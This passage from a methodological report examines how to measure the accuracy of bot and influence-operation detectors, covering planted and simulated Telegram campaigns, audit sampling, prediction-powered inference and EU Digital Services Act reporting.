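A fourth detector, which looks for similar wording, had AUCs between 0.63 and 1.00. The fifth compares the meaning of posts, even when one is in English and the other in Russian. Its AUC was 1.00 for all 18 campaigns in which each channel promoted the story four times a day.

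The other two campaigns were quieter, with one such post per channel per day. For one of them, this semantic detector still had an AUC of 0.94, but on average only one of the ten channels it scored highest belonged to the campaign. The AUC could be high despite this because campaign channels were only about 5% of the total.

For the other quiet campaign, the AUC was 0.87. A threshold low enough to catch eight of its ten channels also flagged about 32 of the 195 ordinary channels (16.6%), so only about one flag in five was correct.

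The false positives were unevenly distributed. The detector flagged about 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics or open-source intelligence, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels. But the detector of similar wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war. Some groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but the community with the most wrong flags evidently depends on the detector and the period. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that channels that relay the same sources as others were at greatest risk.

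The researchers counted every real channel as ordinary, so the true false positive rate may be lower than 16.6%, as in tests on takedown archives. Also, one language model wrote all the campaign channels' posts, including the everyday comments on the news. These posts could resemble each other more than posts from independent channels would, which would make the campaigns easier to detect. A control group of invented channels that posted only everyday comments would show how much this similarity contributed to detection.

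### Simulating the whole platform

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of their Telegram data. A language model played 100 of the channels, using the real channels' histories to choose what to post and forward. Another 20 official and state media channels supplied the news, and for these the researchers replayed the real messages. They knew the status of every channel because they had created all of them except the news sources.

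The simulation seemed fairly realistic. Over three months of data that the researchers had not used to build it, its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated at 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. The simulated channels reacted to the outbreak of war without being instructed to, but their response was much too small.

Every detector failed in this environment. The semantic detector had ranked one campaign perfectly in the real data, but its AUC for that campaign was about 0.6 in the simulation. Across the simulated campaigns, a threshold that caught eight of the ten campaign channels also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones.

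The main reason was that the ordinary channels were too similar to one another. One model had written all their posts in response to the same news, and by the detector's measure the typical simulated channel was about 40 times more like the others than the typical real channel was. The ordinary channels therefore seemed to be coordinating too, and the campaign did not stand out. A second, probably smaller, reason was that the campaign channels published about 45 everyday posts a day instead of ten, which diluted their promotional posts.

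A simulation can therefore reproduce how much people post without reproducing how much they differ. Evaluators need to check that it reproduces the property the detector uses, which for a semantic detector is how similar ordinary accounts are to each other. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly treats variety comparable to that of real people as a critical sign of validity for simulations in general.

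Simulated posts can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If a model writes for all the accounts, the ordinary ones may look coordinated, and a good detector will seem useless. If it writes only for the bots, a detector can score well just by recognising machine-written text. In the Telegram study, a simple classifier distinguished simulated posts from real posts from the same channels with an AUC of 0.96.

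When a benchmark combines accounts from different sources, a detector may learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognizing bots. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) tests detectors on four simulated botnets and adds 1,000 human accounts to one that contained only bots. A detector could separate those humans from the bots using a shortcut, like the word "earthquake" in cresci-2017.

The Telegram simulation also raised the question of how to label ordinary channels that a campaign persuades. When some ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, up to 15 of them began to repeat its story in their own words. In two of the runs, the semantic detector flagged 11 of these 15 channels, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. These 11 are false positives, because the campaign had persuaded them but they were not part of it. A benchmark omits these cases if none of its ordinary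 accounts believe the campaign.

### A simpler simulation of likes

Simulations that use fixed rules instead of language models have assumptions that are easier to inspect. Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard (2023), in *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media*, simulated users who voted for or against a series of posts. Authentic users voted independently, according to their own judgement of each post's quality. Some inauthentic users coordinated, and their votes depended on something other than quality.

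The researchers tested two methods that group users by voting pattern and discard the suspicious ones. After either method, the majority of the remaining votes matched a post's true quality much more often. One method also found more of the inauthentic users. Since the researchers had assigned every user's type, they could count exactly how many inauthentic users each method missed and how many genuine users it wrongly flagged.

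The assumption that authentic users vote independently makes the task easier than on a real platform, where supporters of one party like the same posts without being told to. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data has "limited ecological validity", meaning that the results may not carry over to real settings.

Such tests are still useful as a first step, because a detector that fails on data that satisfy its assumptions is unlikely to work on data that violate them. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues tried their coordination detector on simple synthetic cases before moving to labelled campaigns from Twitter's archives.

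### Are planted campaigns realistic?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted campaigns resemble what evaluators imagine, and real ones may not. The Telegram campaigns followed patterns from published research, but their channels had only two weeks of history, and no human operator adjusted them as they ran. Their designers also varied the features that the detectors measure, such as shared links and timing. The results therefore don't show how the detectors would perform on operations with other strengths or weaknesses.

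The researchers' choice of campaigns affects averages most. For each of 20 types of Telegram campaign, they took the semantic detector's highest-scoring channels, as many as the campaign had. On average, 90% of these channels belonged to the campaign. But the researchers made 18 of the 20 campaigns loud. If half had been quiet, the average would have been about 53%. Nobody knows what share of real operations is quiet, so neither figure is an estimate of how well the detector would do in practice.

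Bought accounts are less vulnerable to the objection because researchers do not invent them, but buy the same product as other customers. In the 2019 edition of its report, NATO StratCom COE estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement was commercial, but that up to four in five of the accounts used for manipulation on Facebook had also engaged with political content. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found vendors' accounts amplifying political or military content on every platform except Instagram. Removal rates for these accounts are therefore relevant to real manipulation, though mainly to inflated engagement. They provide little evidence about operatives who hold conversations under a false identity.

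Takedown archives contain only operations that a platform caught, so they probably include few campaigns as quiet as the two the semantic detector struggled with. Good results on both archived and planted campaigns are better evidence of a detector's accuracy than a higher score on either alone, because the two tests have different weaknesses.

Failure on a planted campaign is also easier to interpret than success. If a real operation could behave like the quiet Telegram campaigns, they are enough to refute a claim that semantic similarity reliably finds coordinated channels. The 18 successes support the claim only for operations that resemble the planted ones, and nobody can tell how many do without knowing about the operations that haven't been caught.

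## Audits and the evidence a credible accuracy claim needs

Suppose a developer runs its detector on accounts posting about an election and states that 70% of those it flagged in October were bots. Planted accounts can't confirm this, because the figure describes real accounts. Confirming it requires an audit, in which people judge a random sample of the flagged accounts and count the bots.

### What has to be true

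The claim holds only if it meets five conditions.

1. The developer has stated what counts as a bot.
2. The sample is random and comes from the accounts flagged in that population and month.
3. The people who label the sample do not know the scores, and somebody has measured how often they are wrong.
4. The developer fixed the threshold before seeing any labels.
5. Somebody repeats the check for as long as people rely on the figure.

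A target that is narrow enough to check may be a poor measure of what readers care about. Auditors can record facts about each account, such as the share of automated posts and whether the profile hides its owner, instead of a verdict. Anyone who uses a different definition can then recalculate the classifier's precision.

Outsiders have no list of a platform's accounts, so they can't draw a random sample of them. They can still measure precision, because that takes only a list of the flagged accounts, which they have after running the detector. They then have to state which population they collected, such as accounts that used certain hashtags on certain dates. Accounts that disappear before anyone can judge them are a harder problem, since platforms probably remove bots more often than people. The dispute over Botometer's German flags was partly about such accounts. Auditors can avoid most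 such losses by saving each account's profile and posts on the day they score it.

The most serious objection is that if experts could label bots reliably, there would be no measurement problem to solve. But a few experts can spend an hour on each of several hundred accounts, using evidence that would take far too long to gather for millions. An auditor can also partly measure the experts' error rate by mixing in accounts of known status, such as planted bots and volunteers' accounts. Real operatives may be harder to recognise than planted bots, so the true error rate is probably higher than the measured one.

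Even moderate label errors can distort a precision estimate. Suppose experts label 49% of the flagged accounts as bots, but tests on known accounts show that the experts recognise only 80% of bots and mistake 5% of people for bots. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a corrected precision of (0.49 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 59%.

Experts who judge a coordinated group without seeing the detector's score still need to see all of its members, because a single profile can look harmless. The auditor can show them whole groups, mixed with equally active groups that the detector did not flag.

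Nobody knows beforehand which threshold suits a new population, so the developer can choose it on one labelled sample, fix it, and then measure precision on another. Using the same sample for both inflates the measured precision. For example, if a detector's true precision is 50% at ten different settings, and the developer tests each setting on a different set of 100 flagged accounts, the best of the ten will appear to have a precision of about 58%.

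An accuracy figure measured in October describes only that month, but people go on using it after the detector's scores and the accounts have changed. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that Botometer's verdicts on some accounts changed within three months, and they recommend repeating the validation over time. Labelling 100 newly flagged accounts each month would give a margin of error of about nine percentage points if around 70% were correctly flagged. That is enough to detect a fall to 50%, but not a fall to 65%.

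### Designing the audit

An audit that measures both wrong flags and missed accounts could run as follows.

1. Write down the target, population, dates and threshold, and save every account's score and public posts.
2. Divide the accounts into bands by score, with a boundary at the threshold.
3. Draw a random sample from each band, taking a larger share of the accounts near the threshold.
4. Remove the scores, add some accounts of known status and shuffle.
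5. Give each account to at least three experts, who work separately and can answer "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". Let them discuss disagreements only after recording their first answers.
6. Give each labelled account a weight equal to the number of accounts in its band divided by the number labelled there.

Suppose a detector scores a million accounts with a threshold of 0.80, and the experts label 2,000 of them.

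| Score | Accounts | Labelled | Judged positive | Weight | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 (flagged) | 2,000 | 200 | 170 | 10 | 1,700 |
| 0.80–0.95 (flagged) | 8,000 | 400 | 160 | 20 | 3,200 |
| 0.60–0.80 | 40,000 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.00–0.60 | 950,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 950 |

The detector flagged 10,000 accounts, of which an estimated 4,900 are positive, so its precision is 49%, with a margin of error of about four points. The whole population contains an estimated 7,850 positives, so the detector's sensitivity is 62%. The labelled accounts must be weighted because the auditor deliberately sampled so many with high scores. Without weighting, 17.6% of them are positive, compared with a weighted estimate of 0.8% for the whole population.

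Based on the same labels, raising the threshold to 0.95 would increase precision to 85% and cut sensitivity to 22%, while lowering it to 0.60 would cut precision to 14% and increase sensitivity to 88%.

Oversampling near the threshold is useful because accounts there are hardest to classify, so each label removes more uncertainty. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general rule, which is to sample trusted labels in proportion to the remaining uncertainty and then reweight. The rule does not always favour the threshold. In the example, the single positive in the lowest band stands for 950 accounts, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 5,300. That uncertainty alone would put sensitivity anywhere between 40% and 71%. An auditor who cares mainly about missed accounts should take most of the labels from the lowest band.

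An audit should account for "cannot tell" answers by reporting its result as a range. If the experts could not decide about 40 of the 400 accounts scored between 0.80 and 0.95, the precision would range from 49% (all 40 negative) to 57% (all 40 positive). One undecided account in the lowest band could add as many as 950 estimated positives.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser propose a simpler check, in which researchers label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged accounts, stratified if the accounts differ in language or topic. They suggest reporting Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the detector and the human coders agree beyond chance. Alpha is a useful warning sign, but it combines wrong flags and missed accounts in one number, so a reader can't calculate precision from it.

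### Combining a few trusted labels with many flags

A researcher who wants to know how common bots are can also use the detector's output on accounts that nobody has labelled. Prediction-powered inference does this by using a small labelled sample to measure the detector's error and subtracting that error from the result for the whole population. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as:

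prevalence = share flagged among the unlabelled accounts − average of (flag − label) in the labelled sample

Suppose a detector flags 16.25% of a million accounts as bots. Among 2,000 other accounts from the same population, it flags 330, while experts label 290 as bots. The detector's share is too high by 40 / 2,000, or two percentage points. Subtracting that from 16.25% gives an estimated prevalence of 14.25%.

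The method needs no assumption about the detector's mistakes. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe this as its key strength and high-quality labels as its biggest requirement. The method also requires researchers to control how they choose the accounts to label.

A poor detector can make the estimate less precise, but it does not bias the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) therefore gives a version of the formula that multiplies every flag by a tuning factor, λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 removes the detector's flags from the estimate. The best value depends on how closely the flags follow the labels. The table shows the margins of error for a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, using 2,000 labels and a million unlabelled accounts.

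| Method | Margin at 15% bots | Margin at 1% bots |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±1.6 points | ±0.44 points |
| Labels and flags, λ = 1 | ±1.2 points | ±0.97 points |
| Labels and flags, best λ | ±1.1 points | ±0.41 points |

When bots are common, the detector's flags reduce the margin of error more than 2,000 extra labels would. When bots are rare, using the flags at full strength (λ = 1) more than doubles the margin of error, because a sample of 2,000 accounts contains about 20 bots and 99 wrong flags, and the number of wrong flags varies by chance much more than the number of bots. With the best weight, λ of about 0.14, the flags still help, but only as much as 11% more labels would.

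Researchers can use such calculations to decide how many labels they need. To estimate a prevalence of 15% to within one percentage point, they would need about 4,900 labels alone, or about 2,300 if they also used this detector's predictions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for these calculations and warns against planning a study as if predictions were trusted labels. In this example, that mistake would lead researchers to expect a margin of 0.07 percentage points, less than a tenth of the real one.

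The detector also must not have been trained on the accounts in the labelled sample. If it was, its errors would look too small and the confidence interval would be too narrow, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). For bot detectors, this means checking the sample against public training datasets.

### When the trusted labels are wrong

Prediction-powered inference estimates the share of accounts that the experts would label as bots, so if the experts are wrong, the estimate is wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, 1% of accounts were bots, but imperfect labels put the share at 5.85%. With such labels, the estimate would approach 5.85% as the sample grew. Even if the detector were perfect, the correction would move the estimate from the true 1% toward 5.85%. The confidence interval would not show this bias because it covers only sampling error.

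If the experts' error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true 1%. But if their specificity is 0.95 and is measured as 0.96, the estimate more than doubles, and a few hundred accounts of known status are far too few to measure specificity that precisely.

Egami and Shin propose an alternative that needs no trusted labels. It combines three or more imperfect measurements, for example from different language models, and relies on a milder form of the independence assumption in latent class models. The method allows the measurements to share mistakes that come from features the researcher has recorded, such as the difficulty of a text, but not mistakes that come from unrecorded features. This limits its use for detecting influence operations, because a careful operative hides the kind of evidence the researcher would need to record.

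### Accounts the detector missed

Flags don't distinguish between unflagged accounts, so they can't show which of these accounts are positive. Estimating sensitivity therefore requires labels for a great many unflagged accounts.

Suppose a detector has found 2,000 positive accounts and left a million unflagged. An auditor labels 300 random unflagged accounts and finds no positives. The detector could still have missed most of the positive accounts. If 1% of the unflagged accounts were positive, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the 95% upper confidence bound on that share is about 1%. At that bound, the detector would have missed 10,000 accounts, and its sensitivity would be 2,000 / 12,000, or 17%.

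In general, if n random accounts contain no positives, the share of positives could still be about 3 / n.

| Unflagged accounts labelled, none positive | Most accounts that could be missed | Lowest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 500 | 80% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 95% |

If three experts spend ten minutes each on an account, labelling 6,000 accounts takes 3,000 hours. The labels also have to be extremely accurate. Experts who mistake one ordinary account in 1,000 for a positive would wrongly label about six of the 6,000. Extrapolated from the sample, those errors would look like 1,000 accounts that the detector missed, and a detector that had missed nothing would appear to have a sensitivity of 67%. Investigating the few apparent positives more thoroughly can remove most of these errors, but it can't recover positives that the experts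 mistook for ordinary accounts.

Auditors can also search for missed accounts where they are most likely to be, such as among accounts that share a device with a confirmed operative. This finds more of them for the same effort, but it gives only an upper limit on sensitivity. If the classifier correctly flagged 2,000 accounts and the search finds 500 that it missed, sensitivity is at most 80%. Only a random sample can put a limit on how many missed accounts the search didn't find.

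### Who could run an audit

Platforms are in the best position to label accounts because they hold login, device and payment data that outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in the result. An outside statistician could therefore draw the random sample, hide the classifier's scores from the platform's staff, and mix in bought fake accounts that the staff would not recognise. The staff would then label the accounts, and their labels for the bought ones would show how many fake accounts they miss.

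Outsiders working alone have less data than they used to. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the year after X ended free access to its data (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers two possible remedies, a duty to publish error rates and a right of access for researchers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of automated moderation system, such as each classifier. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language, and they report every six months, within two months of the end of the period. The first reports in the common format covered the second half of 2025.

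*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these reports for eight platforms. The first three columns of figures below come from that paper. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of tested items that must have broken the rules for those figures to be consistent. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, that share is (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P) / P).

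| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
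| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The calculation assumes that each platform measured accuracy, precision and recall on the same items. Snapchat can't have done so, because its precision of 94% and recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least 89%, and it reported a lower one. It may have averaged each figure over several systems or countries.

If the assumption holds for the others, their test sets were very different. On a set like TikTok's, a program that removed everything would have a precision of about 96%. On a set like YouTube's, a program that removed nothing would be 98.9% accurate, the same as YouTube's system. Out of a million items, YouTube's system would have caught about 16 of 10,800 violations. The high figures in the table are therefore not evidence of good performance on ordinary posts, and they can't be used to rank the platforms.

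The rules allow this because their instructions on accuracy do not specify how to draw a sample or who should label it. The instructions call for recall "for automatically removed content", although recall also depends on the violations the system did not remove. Platforms must explain their choice of indicator in a column for context, but they can choose their own method.

The figures cover automated moderation as a whole. The regulation has categories for foreign information manipulation and for inauthentic accounts, but platforms use these to count their actions, not to report accuracy for each category. Reporting by language is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

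The DSA also requires independent audits and risk assessments. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that these compare companies with the risks named in the law and do not establish whether users are safe. In one of the 2026 filings, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether it had missed others.

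### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request two kinds of data from very large platforms. Researchers seeking public data apply directly to the platform. According to European Commission (2025) guidance, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need to study risks to society. Researchers seeking data that is not public must first be vetted by a national regulator. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asks applicants to check whether public data would be enough before they apply (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

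An audit would usually need the second route. The auditor might need only one fact about each sampled account, such as whether it shares a device with accounts the platform has already removed, rather than raw login records. This narrower request would be easier to justify as proportionate. Researchers may request data that is not listed in the platforms' published catalogues, according to the access rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

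Few researchers have tried the system. The process opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that none had led to access by then. The Commission has also enforced the duty to provide public data. It fined X in its first decision under the DSA and approved X's plan to comply in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). In August it added Reddit to the list of very large platforms, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The access rules will therefore cover the platform that supplied the only test of detectors on one operation across two platforms.

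Companies still publish records of influence operations, but not always in a form that an auditor can use. Meta still issues threat reports, including one for the second half of 2026. Companies that signed the EU's disinformation code have published their first reports since it became part of the DSA framework, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026). These reports describe operations and countermeasures, but an auditor needs a list of accounts with the evidence for each. For such lists, researchers still depend largely on Twitter's old archives.

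### How much evidence each use needs

The same detector can be good enough for one purpose and unacceptable for another, because the cost of a wrong flag differs.

| Use | What a wrong flag does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate research | Biases an estimate | Trusted labels for a random sample of the population studied |
| Lead for investigators | Wastes an investigator's time | Better precision among the top scores than a random search would have |
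| Public accusation | Damages a person's or group's reputation | Evidence about the accused accounts that does not come from the detector |
| Account removal | Takes away a user's voice and contacts | A very low false positive rate on the whole platform, repeated checks and appeals |

Researchers who study averages can tolerate many wrong flags if they measure the errors and correct for them. Egami and Shin warn that without a correction, even measurements more than 90% accurate can cause substantial bias, because mistakes are rarely random. For example, if a detector tends to flag very active people by mistake, a study that compares posting rates will find that "bots" post more, partly because of those errors.

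An investigator can work with much weaker evidence. Smith and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce the number of accounts that need manual inspection. On their four topics, the area under the precision-sensitivity curve was 76 to 580 times that of a naive baseline. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an operation, and a detector's top 100 accounts include ten that do. Ninety of the leads are wrong, but a random sample of 100 accounts would contain only 0.1 operation accounts on average.

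Even at a precision of 95%, publishing those 100 accounts would falsely accuse about five people, and the detector can't identify which five. Accusations against whole groups need checking too. After strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting Germany's AfD party, the American MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet. Graphika, a company that studies influence operations, analysed the claims and found no notable decline. Bots may still have supported these movements, but the supposed silence was not evidence of them.

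Platforms have to consider the number of people harmed as well as precision. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, a million of them fake, and removes every account its detector flags. If the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, nearly nine in ten removals would be correct, but about 99,000 genuine users would lose their accounts.

Appeals provide a partial check. The DSA rules require platforms to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. If a platform removes 1,000 accounts, receives 100 appeals and reverses 40 decisions, at most 96% of the removals were right. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, only 60% were right. Labelling a random sample of the unappealed removals would show which figure is closer to the truth.

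### What an accuracy report should state

- The target, and how the experts labelled doubtful cases.
- The population, the dates, how the auditor collected the accounts, and how many disappeared before labelling.
- The version of the detector, the threshold, and when the developer chose it.
- The number of accounts and labels in each score band, and the weights.
- Who labelled the accounts, what evidence they saw, how they did on accounts of known status, and how often they answered "cannot tell".
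- Precision and sensitivity with margins of error, and the number of unflagged accounts behind the sensitivity figure.
- The date of the latest check, and the uses for which the evidence is sufficient.
- The list of flagged accounts, or how a vetted researcher can obtain it.
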